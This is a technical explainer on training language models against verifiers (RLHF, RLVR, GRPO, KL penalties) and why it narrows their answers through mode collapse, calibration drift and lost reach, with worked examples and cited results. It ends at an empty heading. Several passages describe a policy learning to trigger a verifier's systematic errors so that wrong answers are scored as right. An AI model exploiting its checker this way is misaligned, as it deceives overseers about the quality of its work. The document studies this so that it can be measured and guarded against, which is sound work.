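# Training AI models toward answers their verifier is confident about, and how it narrows what they do

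## What a verifier is and what it means to train on its confidence

In machine learning, a verifier is anything that scores a model's answers, such as a program that compares a final number with an answer key, a set of software tests, a second model that predicts what people will like, a person, or the model itself. To train a language model with a verifier, AI companies have the model answer a question many times, score the answers with the verifier, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure produced much of language models' recent progress in mathematics and programming, and an earlier version turned text predictors into usable chatbots.

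Training on a verifier's confidence favours the answers the verifier scores highly. These overlap only partly with the right answers, and researchers suspect that training on the mismatch narrows a model in several ways.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Two samples from the same model can therefore give different answers to the same question, so it is more accurate to say that the model has a distribution over answers than a single answer. A model seen this way is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is usually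 the whole answer. The base model is the policy before the training under discussion.

Suppose a policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. In 100 samples, it might give the right total, 77, 60 times and various wrong totals the other 40 times. The 60 right answers may also differ, with some adding the primes from left to right and others first pairing them into round numbers. Each distinct kind of answer is a mode. The probabilities of all the answers sum to one, so when training makes one answer more likely, it makes the others less likely in total.

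Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers sampled from a policy is right, so pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose that on a test with two problems, policy A always solves the first and never the second, while policy B solves the first problem half the time and the second 10% of the time. A's pass@1 is 50% and B's is 30%. With ten samples per problem, A still scores 50%, but B scores about 83%, because it almost certainly solves the first problem at least once and has a 65% chance of solving the second. So a policy's pass@1 can rise while its pass@k falls. Neither metric measures how many different methods a policy uses, so a policy with one method for a problem can score the same on both as a policy with five.

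*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) says that papers sometimes mix up pass@k with two other metrics. One is the average accuracy over k samples, which is only a steadier estimate of pass@1. The other is the accuracy of a majority vote among the k samples, which can be zero on a problem where pass@k is high.

### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare an answer with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, using string rules, numerical tolerances or algebra. A checker that only matches strings may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2".

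Other checkers run the answer. A test suite executes a program on a set of inputs, so it accepts a faulty program if none of those inputs triggers the fault. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, but it guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone translated the original problem incorrectly, a valid proof will prove the wrong statement.

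Where no key or test exists, developers turn to other models. A reward model is a language model with its output layer changed to produce one number per answer. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. Outcome reward models instead predict whether an answer will end up correct, and process reward models score each step of the reasoning. A judge model is an ordinary language model instructed to read the question and the answer and write a verdict. People can also judge answers directly, at much greater cost. The policy can also score itself, for instance by taking its own most common answer as the key. Researchers call a reward with no outside check an intrinsic reward.

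### Four ways of using the verdicts

The simplest way to use a verifier leaves the model unchanged. In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N answers and the user sees only the one the verifier scores highest. This isn't training, but Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) include it in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* to help identify where a trained policy's defects come from. If best-of-N has the same defect, the verifier is the more likely cause, and if only the trained policy has it, the optimisation is.

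In self-training, the policy samples many answers, the verifier accepts some, and the developer trains the policy to imitate the accepted ones, often for several rounds. The "self-taught reasoner", or STaR, was an early example. Lambert calls the general method rejection sampling. Kirk and colleagues use the same name for best-of-N, so a reader can't tell from the name alone whether the model changed.

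Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers. They then fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers. Finally the policy generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. The quantity it raises is usually not the bare score but

reward = reward-model score − β × KL,

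where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from its starting point. This KL penalty is a leash. A large β keeps the policy near the model it started from, and a small β lets it chase the score.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the training loop but replaces the reward model with a correctness check, which typically gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, partly because they consider these checks harder to exploit than a reward model and partly to let the policy explore.

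A common algorithm for RLVR is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the policy samples a group of answers, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one, that answer gets +2.65. If it accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

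The formula has no term for whether an accepted answer is correct or whether it resembles the other accepted answers. A lucky guess, a standard solution and a strange new one all get +1.73 if they are accepted. They may not fare equally well over a long training run, though, because repeated updates tend to concentrate probability on a few answers.

### Four meanings of "confident"

"The verifier is confident in this answer" can mean at least four things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

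A verifier's confidence can simply mean that it accepted the answer. A pass from a test suite doesn't show how certain that verdict is, since a program receives a 1 whether it passed three tests or three thousand.

Confidence can mean a high score. The usual reward model is based on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores: 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)). Scores of 3 and 1 imply an 88% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and so do scores of 103 and 101. A score of 3 is therefore high or low only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt, and it is not the probability that the answer is correct.

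Some verifiers do give such a probability, for example 0.9 for "the final answer is correct". Of the four readings, only this one is a claim with a definite numerical meaning, so an observer can directly check only this one against the facts.

Confidence can also mean agreement among several verifiers or among many samples from one model. Agreement is stronger evidence when the judgments are more independent. If three judges each accept a certain wrong answer one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three accept it one time in a thousand. If they always make the same errors, all three accept it one time in ten, so the second and third judges add nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of language-model judges are correlated.

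Under any of these readings, the verifier-confident region is the set of answers that the verifier accepts or scores highly, whether or not they are right.

### Calibration, and why it may not last

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. For example, if a reward model gives some answers 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*). A standard measure is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by stated probability, and the error is the average gap between each group's average stated probability and its share of right answers, weighted by group size.

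Good calibration alone does not make a verifier useful. If 40% of the answers in a set are right, a verifier that assigns 0.4 to every answer has zero calibration error but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a verifier may rank right answers above wrong ones quite reliably while all its probabilities are too high. For this reason, *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on verifiers for programming agents, treats calibration and ranking separately and argues that training needs both.

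Calibration also depends on which answers it is measured on. Developers usually measure it on a fixed test set, and training then changes the answers the policy gives. An invented example shows that this change can spoil the calibration even if the policy learns no tricks. In the example, the verifier scores 100 answers to an easy question and 100 to a hard one. It gives 0.9 to 90 of the easy question's answers, of which 85 are right, and to only 10 of the hard question's answers, of which 5 are right. In total, 90 of the 100 answers scored 0.9 are right, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated at that level.

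Suppose we then train the policy until it produces only answers that score 0.9, and the mix of right and wrong among those answers stays the same on each question. About 94 out of 100 answers to the easy question are right, and 50 out of 100 to the hard one. Across both questions, an answer that scores 0.9 is now right 72% of the time. The verifier hasn't changed, but high scores on the hard question used to be rare, so its unreliability there barely affected the average. After training, high scores are as common on the hard question as on the easy one.

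Real policies can do worse than this, because they can also learn what triggers the verifier's errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Once we know whether an answer is right, random errors are independent of the question and answer, and their rate stays constant through training. Systematic errors depend on something in the question or answer, such as a keyword, so their rate can change as the policy learns to produce or avoid it.

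Surveys often warn that a policy in training gradually moves away from the data its reward model was trained on, which can leave the scores miscalibrated. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *No Free Checker* (2026), which covers verifiers for robots, both make this point. *No Free Checker* also suggests scoring the policy's behaviour a second time at each checkpoint, using a panel of verifiers that played no part in its training. A policy that has really improved should score well with both the panel and the verifier used in training.

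### One hundred answers

The suspected effects are easiest to distinguish in a table. Suppose a policy produces 100 answers and an ideal judge, better than the verifier, can tell which are right.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The 5 wrong answers that the verifier accepts are false positives, and the 10 right answers that it rejects are false negatives. If a developer keeps only the accepted answers, accuracy rises from 40% to 86% (30 out of 35). This large gain explains why the method is so popular. But the developer also throws away a quarter of the right answers and trains the policy on 5 wrong ones as though they were right.

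The 86% depends on how often the policy is right as well as on the verifier. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by two rates, the share of right answers it accepts (here 75%) and the share of wrong answers it rejects (here about 92%). If both rates stay the same but the policy gets harder questions, on which only 10 answers in 100 are right, the verifier accepts on average 7.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones. Half of the answers the policy learns from are then wrong.

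Mode collapse happens within the right-and-accepted cell. Before training, the 30 answers there might use three methods, with 20 using the first, 8 the second and 2 the third. After training, the cell might hold 90 answers, all using the first method. The policy has then lost two of its three ways of solving the problem, even though the verifier has made no mistakes and accuracy has more than doubled.

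Lost reach concerns right answers so rare that a sample of 100 will probably miss them. A policy that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of about 63%. If training drives that small probability to zero, the policy can no longer solve the problem, but pass@1 barely changes. Loss of novelty is closely related, but it concerns answers unlike those in the verifier's training data or reference solutions. An unfamiliar right answer may disappear because the policy seldom samples it or because the verifier fails to recognise it.

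Avoidance starts with the 10 right answers in the rejected column. Under GRPO, in a group with mixed verdicts, each of them gets a negative advantage, just as a rejected wrong answer would. If they have something in common, such as being long or making claims that are hard to check, training can push the policy away from answers of that sort in general. Developers who train only on what they can score also leave out questions that have no usable verifier, however important those questions are.

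Training produces hidden errors when the wrong-and-accepted cell grows. The 5 answers in that cell earn the same reward as the 30 right answers the verifier accepts, and if they share a feature that is easy to reproduce, 5 can become 20 or 50. The training log records how many answers the verifier accepted, so a rise from 35 to 80 looks the same whether the new answers are right or wrong. Telling them apart requires a check that the policy was not trained against.

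## Why training on verdicts concentrates a model's answers

Trained policies often drop some valid methods, although a perfect verifier gives no extra reward for doing so. One way to see why is to work out which policy would score best under the training objective, then check whether training reaches it.

### The policy that scores best

Fix one question. Let a(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, q(y) the probability that a trained policy gives it, and r(y) the verifier's reward. RLHF, and RLVR when developers keep the KL penalty, try to raise

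J(q) = average reward under q − β × KL(q‖a),

where KL(q‖a) is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers drawn from q. The policy with the highest J is

p_β(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the tilted distribution: the base model's probabilities, each multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled.

The proof is short. Taking logarithms gives log p_β(y) = log a(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Put that into the definition of KL(q‖p_β) and the terms rearrange to

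KL(q‖p_β) = log Z − J(q)/β.

Z doesn't depend on q, so raising J is the same as lowering KL(q‖p_β). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so p_β is the unique best policy. Training with a KL penalty therefore pulls the policy toward a target that the base model, the verifier and β have already fixed.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw most of their conclusions from the ratio between two answers under this target. Z cancels, leaving

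p_β(y₁) / p_β(y₂) = a(y₁) / a(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β).

The trained model's odds between two answers are the base model's odds times a factor that depends only on the gap in reward and on β. The factor's effect on right answers depends on whether the verifier gives a pass-or-fail verdict or a graded score.

### Pass or fail: the filtered model

If every accepted answer earns 1 and every rejected one earns 0, any two accepted answers have the same reward, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the base model. The odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one rise by a factor of exp(1/β). As β shrinks, this factor grows and the probability of the rejected answers approaches zero. The result is the filtered model, which is the base model with the rejected answers removed and the probabilities of the others scaled up in proportion.

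In the earlier example, the verifier accepted 35 of 100 answers. Three different methods produced 20, 8 and 2 right answers, and the other 5 were false positives. The filtered model would use the three methods 57%, 23% and 6% of the time and give a false positive the remaining 14%. The rarest method would become almost three times as common as before. So if training with binary rewards and a small KL penalty reached its ideal end point, the model would lose no accepted method.

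Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that among all policies that give only accepted answers, the filtered model is the closest to the base model. He also works out what a given β asks for. If the base model passes the verifier with probability A, the tilted distribution passes with probability

A × exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A × exp(1/β)).

Reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of about 0.45 on a question the base model passes half the time, and about 0.23 on one it passes a tenth of the time. The β that lifts the easier question from 50% to 90% lifts the harder one only from 10% to 50%. Developers normally use one β for all questions, so a β low enough for the hard ones puts much more pressure on the easy ones than they need.

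### Graded scores: confidence becomes a preference

Now suppose the verifier scores one right answer 0.95 and another right answer 0.80. At β = 0.05 the factor is exp(0.15/0.05), or about 20. If the base model gave the two answers equally often, the best policy gives the first one 20 times as often. It gives the second less often, though it is just as correct, because the verifier's confidence in it was slightly lower, perhaps only because it was worded in an unfamiliar way.

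Small gaps in reward matter this much because the target depends exponentially on reward. GX-Chen and colleagues find that with a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the target favours the higher-scoring answer by more than 10⁴³ to one.

The same effect occurs with reward models fitted to human preferences. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a 2-point lead corresponded to an 88% preference, or odds of about 7.4 to one. At β = 1, the KL-penalised target multiplies the base model's odds by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7.4 to the tenth power, or nearly 500 million. The policy then almost always gives the preferred answer, even though about one person in eight prefers the other.

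With graded scores, a rare answer can also become the most likely one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer scores 0.75 and an answer about seven times rarer scores 1.0. The ratio formula predicts that the target will favor the rare answer once β falls below about 0.13, and in the simulation the switch happens between 0.15 and 0.10. But this mostly replaces one dominant answer with another, since the two are equally likely only at the crossover.

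A KL penalty does not rule out mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that it does, after proving that the optimal policy under the penalty gives every answer a non-zero probability, provided the base model does. The proof is correct, but an answer with odds of 10⁴³ to one against it also has a non-zero probability, and nobody will ever sample it.

### What changes without the penalty

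When the KL penalty is dropped (β = 0) and rewards are binary, J is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer. A policy that repeats one accepted solution word for word scores 1, as do the filtered model and a policy that divides its answers evenly among a thousand valid solutions. Dymetman calls this a degeneracy, meaning that infinitely many policies tie for the best score under the objective. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove the same point and note that GRPO has the same degeneracy, since it gives every accepted answer in a group the same advantage.

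When rewards are graded and there is no penalty, answers usually don't tie for the top score. The best policy therefore puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the next one scores only slightly lower.

A tiny penalty breaks the binary tie in favour of the filtered model, but only by a small margin. For two policies that always pass, the difference in J is β times the difference in their distances from the base model. Cutting β by a factor of ten therefore cuts the reward for keeping variety by the same factor, without changing the reward for passing the verifier.

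### Dymetman's five answers

Dymetman illustrates this effect with a question that has five possible answers. The verifier accepts the first three, and the base model gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The table shows the four policies he compares and adds the value of J for each at two settings of β. "Distance" is the total variation distance from the filtered model, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

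| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers | Accepted | Distance | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near copy of it | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.54 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| First answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

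The near copy beats both concentrated policies at β = 0.1 but comes last at β = 0.01. It keeps the right answers in almost the right proportions, but it gives a rejected answer 7% of the time, which outweighs everything else when β is small. The near copy falls behind the lopsided policy once β drops below about 0.06.

The filtered model still scores best in both columns, so a policy that could match it exactly would have no reason to collapse. The incentive to collapse appears when a policy can only come close, because the objective then penalizes the last few rejected answers heavily and missing modes hardly at all.

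### Forward and reverse KL

The value of a KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and much of the dispute over mode collapse is about which order training should use. Reverse KL, KL(policy‖target), averages over the policy's answers, while forward KL, KL(target‖policy), averages over the target's.

Suppose the target splits evenly between two methods. A policy that uses only one of them has a reverse KL of log 2, about 0.69, which is a modest penalty. Its forward KL is infinite because it never gives answers that the target gives half the time. A policy that uses each method 40% of the time and gives a wrong answer the other 20% has a forward KL of only about 0.22, but its reverse KL is infinite because the target never gives wrong answers. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking" because it penalizes answers outside the target, and forward KL "mass-covering" because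 it penalizes gaps in coverage.

Dymetman finds the same asymmetry with the filtered model. As β shrinks, the forward KL from the filtered model to the tilted distribution goes to zero, but the reverse KL from the tilted distribution to the filtered model is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution always gives rejected answers some probability. Language models normally do too, since they give every possible string some probability. So nobody can train a language model by directly minimising its reverse KL to the filtered model, but minimising the forward KL is well defined.

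*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-training already does this when all its samples come from the base model. But self-training can lose a method by chance during sampling. A method that makes up 2 of every 30 accepted answers will be absent from about one in eight batches of 30, and if each round samples from the newest policy, a method that drops out may not return.

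### When the policy cannot represent the filtered model

A language model writes from left to right, and matching the filtered model may require it to coordinate early and late tokens in ways it cannot. Repeating one memorised answer is easier, because the model only has to produce the right next token at each point along a single path. Dymetman argues that this difference in difficulty is why pressure for a high pass rate leads to mode collapse.

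One test of the idea uses a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each of them 0, 1 or 2, and the verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass, and the base model produces one of these about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It therefore cannot match the last token to the first as the filtered model does, where the filtered model is the base model restricted to accepted sequences.

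Starting from the base model, Dymetman raises J by gradient ascent at several values of β. At β = 0.5, the policy still spreads its probability over about 19 sequences. At β = 0.2, it puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a bigram model can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, 97% of its outputs are 000. The six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 have almost no probability left, though together they have about 49% of the filtered model's probability.

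The limits of the bigram model explain the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A copying policy can produce 000, 111 and 222 in their base-model proportions and pass every time. It is also closer to the base model than a policy that only writes 000, so its J is higher. The last stage of the collapse must come from the route that gradient ascent takes. Another of Dymetman's results fits this reading. A policy with full memory can represent the filtered model exactly, yet it still collapses at small β. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduces the collapse.

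The bigram model could have stayed more varied, but it would have passed less often. The version with the lowest forward KL to the filtered model still produces all nine valid sequences, but it passes only about 39% of the time, barely better than the base model. When a policy can't represent the filtered model, there is a tradeoff between coverage and accuracy, and changing the divergence only changes the balance between them.

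### How a common answer becomes more common

Lochab and colleagues explain step by step how training on verdicts can concentrate a model's answers even without a KL penalty or a limited policy. For example, a policy might use three valid methods on a question 20%, 8% and 2% of the time, while GRPO samples answers in groups of eight.

On average a group contains 1.6 answers by the common method, 0.64 by the middle one and 0.16 by the rare one. With equal advantages, the common method receives ten times as much reinforcement as the rare one over many groups. Its probability rises, the next groups contain more of it, and the gap widens. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, they calculate the expected change in the log of the odds between two right answers at each update:

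η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of an accepted answer, K the group size, and π₁ and π₂ the current probabilities. The change is positive whenever the first answer is more common, and it grows as the lead grows.

As the rare method becomes less likely, it appears in fewer of the sampled groups. At a probability of 2% it appears in about 15% of groups, and at 0.1% in fewer than 1%. Groups without it don't reinforce it, and it loses probability whenever the other methods gain. Once its probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per group, it is very unlikely to recover.

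Answers can concentrate even when a model starts out equally likely to use each method. If six accepted answers come from three equally likely methods, the chance of exactly two of each is only about 12%, so luck usually puts one method ahead. In Lochab and colleagues' simulations, GRPO then amplifies whichever answer happened to lead. They compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the same colour. GRPO's effect is stronger, because the leader's expected advantage keeps growing, whereas in the classic urn each colour's expected share stays the same and no colour disappears.

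Small samples explain only part of this. The factor π₁ − π₂ appears in the exact gradient, so larger groups would reduce the role of chance and delay the disappearance of rare methods, but the drift would remain. The drift depends on the update rule. In the same simplified model, a natural-gradient update, which corrects for the way probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, would leave the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. Real networks match neither case exactly, because answers share parameters and reinforcing one solution can also strengthen similar ones.

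### Objective, divergence or updates

Researchers who accept most of this mathematics still disagree about which part of it to call the cause.

GX-Chen and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training objective. They call a policy diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, and by that standard the distribution the objective aims for is often narrow before training begins. If rewards are graded and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small, this target distribution concentrates on the top-scoring answers. If right answers earn equal rewards, it keeps the base model's preferences among them, so an answer the base model favours over another by 15 to one is still favoured by 15 to one, at any β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective, and describes KL penalties as a way to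 counteract it that developers must tune carefully.

Kruszewski and colleagues consider the filtered model a good target and blame the concentration of answers on the use of reverse KL to approach it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also name reverse KL as a primary cause. The disagreement between Kruszewski and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues is partly about values. Kruszewski and colleagues think a policy that keeps the base model's 15-to-one odds has lost nothing, while GX-Chen and colleagues don't consider such a policy diverse.

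There are good reasons to doubt that reverse KL is mode-seeking in general. The textbook account comes from fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, so the curve has to settle on one peak or straddle both. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a flexible enough policy can match the whole target under either forward or reverse KL. In a related argument about forgetting, Lambert says that because a language model has many modes, reverse KL can move one of them toward a new task and leave the old ones alone.

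Swapping the reverse penalty, KL(q‖a), for the forward one, KL(a‖q), does not turn training into forward-KL minimisation. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum, which is β × a(y) / (Λ − r(y)), with Λ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Answers with equal rewards still keep their odds from the base model. For graded rewards, the swap matters more than their summary suggests, at least when β is very small. Suppose two right answers score 0.95 and 0.80, the base model gives each 20% of the time, and everything else scores zero. At β = 0.05, the odds favour the higher-scoring answer by about 15 to one with the forward penalty and 20 to one with the reverse. At β = 0.005, they are about 150 to one with the forward penalty and 10¹³ to one with the reverse.

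Lochab and colleagues say that the objective doesn't favor one correct answer over another, and that the updates determine which ones the model ends up giving. An online essay, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the narrowing to updates that keep reinforcing the same action. It proposes a rule under which reinforcement stops once the policy's predictions account for the reward.

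### Changing one thing at a time

If one of these explanations is right, removing the proposed cause should preserve variety. In the cleanest available test, Kruszewski and colleagues kept the filtered model as the target and varied only the divergence, using a family of divergences whose parameter α runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the proof checker Lean could verify, then tested it on 200 held-out problems.

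| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |

Reducing α from 0.999 to 0.25 raises pass@256 by 7 points, or 14 problems, but lowers pass@1 by nearly 10 points. Both runs have the same target, so the target alone can't explain the difference. But ordinary GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty gets most of the same benefit, solving only three fewer problems than the α = 0.25 run. This favours GX-Chen and colleagues' view that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction.

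Changing α also changes how strongly an answer's frequency affects its reinforcement. In this method, a right answer's reward grows with (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α), where p(y) is its probability under the filtered model and π(y) is its probability under the current policy. The policy produces the answer with probability π(y), so the answer's average reinforcement is proportional to π(y)^α × p(y)^(1−α). Near α = 1 this product is close to π(y), which gives the rich-get-richer rule that Lochab and colleagues describe. At α = 0 it is p(y), which doesn't shrink as the policy produces the answer less often, although a cap on the rewards weakens the effect for very rare answers. The experiment therefore supports the account based on updates about as well as the one based on divergence.

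Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries. Before training, the base model tried each question eight times. On questions it got right at least six times, their method applies only a divergence penalty, computed from right answers saved at the start. On the rest, it applies only the reward. They trained on the Bird benchmark and tested on both Bird and a second benchmark, Spider. "Single answer" below is accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next token.

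| Training | Bird, single answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% |

On Bird, reverse and forward KL are nearly tied at pass@16, and both score higher than training without a penalty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that reverse KL drives the collapse. Forward KL scores higher than reverse KL on Spider, and its lead is larger on mathematics problems, which this training did not cover. On those problems, the average of several pass@k scores was 60.4% for the base model, 61.0% with forward KL, 52.4% with GRPO and 48.5% with reverse KL. Forward KL seems to help more by keeping the model from forgetting other tasks than by widening its choice of answers on the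 trained one.

The method changes more than the divergence, because it also keeps showing the policy saved correct answers. When Li and colleagues applied both the penalty and the reward to every question, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO. The amount of this rehearsal evidently matters, whichever direction of KL is used.

Forward KL doesn't always help, either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept the policy too random.

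Lochab and colleagues left out the KL penalty and changed how GRPO divides reinforcement among accepted answers. Their method, UCPO, keeps the total the same but moves some of it from likely answers to unlikely ones. If a group contains three accepted answers with probabilities of 20%, 8% and 2%, GRPO gives each the same advantage. With UCPO's mixing weight at one half, they would get about 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 times that amount.

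With UCPO instead of GRPO, average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 74.8% to 78.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 79.7% to 83.3% and from 68.4% to 73.2% for two 7-billion-parameter models. Pass@1 barely changed for the larger models and fell by 2 points for the small one. The share of equations in a correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem rose from 0.182 to 0.215. Neither method used a KL penalty in these runs, so a badly chosen one can't have caused the concentration that UCPO reduced.

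The gains don't establish that UCPO's explanation is right, though. A method that adds a bonus for token-level uncertainty reached an average pass@64 of 83.1% on one of the 7-billion-parameter models, against UCPO's 83.3%, without raising the diversity of equations. UCPO also measures rarity by the probability of the whole text, and a text may be improbable because it uses a rare method or because it explains a common one in long-winded wording. UCPO's ideal of giving every right answer equal probability makes sense if an "answer" means a method. Applied to texts, it would favour rambling, because there are far more long correct solutions than short ones.

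GX-Chen and colleagues changed the reward instead. They add a bonus to right answers that are rare under the base model, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely in the target. If the most common right answer has a base probability of 20% and another has 2%, the rarer one's bonus at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12. They report better quality and diversity in language and chemistry models, with either direction of KL. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The paper presents this as a repair of the objective, but it also cancels the extra reinforcement that common answers get from being sampled more often.

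The proposed causes overlap, as do the remedies. With graded scores and a small β, the objective alone is enough to cause collapse. With binary rewards and little or no penalty, which is common in RLVR, the best explanation is that varied and repetitive policies score almost equally under the objective, so updates that favour frequent answers make the policy repetitive. The evidence that the choice of divergence is a separate cause is weaker, because changing the divergence has also changed the updates or the training data.

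Kruszewski and colleagues propose, for future work, an experiment that could show whether the way training reaches a high α affects how narrow the policy becomes. Training would start near forward KL and raise α gradually. If the finished policy keeps more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path matters. If it ends up just as narrow, the cause is the best policy that the network can represent under the high-α divergence. Dymetman's three-token model collapsed much less when it started from a moderate β, which suggests that the path matters, but a language model has far more ways to fall short of the filtered model than a policy choosing among 27 sequences.

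## Mode collapse: fewer kinds of right answer

In mode collapse, a policy's right answers become concentrated on fewer modes than before training. The name comes from research on generative adversarial networks, image generators that sometimes learned to draw only a few kinds of picture. An online post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, applied it to language models after its author noticed odd behavior in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When a prompt asked whether bugs are real, the model concentrated its probability on a few stock phrases, while the older davinci model spread it widely.

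OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, as the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* points out. This method is closer to self-training than to reinforcement learning, though many people had earlier blamed the model's mode collapse on RLHF.

### When two answers count as one

Suppose a model writes ten proofs that there are infinitely many primes. In each one, it multiplies the primes in a finite list, adds one, and shows that the result has a prime factor missing from the list. The proofs count as one mode because they use the same argument, even though they differ in length and no two share a sentence. If the model used to give a second argument as well, such as showing that the reciprocals of the primes add up to infinity, and now never does, its answers have collapsed into one mode.

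Sometimes it is unclear whether two answers count as different. A proof that there are infinitely many primes can add one to a factorial instead of to a product of primes. Most students would call this the same idea, but somebody cataloguing proofs might not. The right grouping depends on why someone wants variety, so any measurement of variety needs an explicit rule for when two answers match.

The rule for deciding which answers count as different can change a result. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) includes a programming task in which a program must return a divisor of n. When returning d and returning n/d counted as different answers, one training method produced 0.43 more kinds of answer per problem than another. The advantage shrank to 0.08 when the two counted as the same answer, although it stayed above 0.5 with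 a differently worded prompt.

### Entropy, model collapse and models that resemble one another

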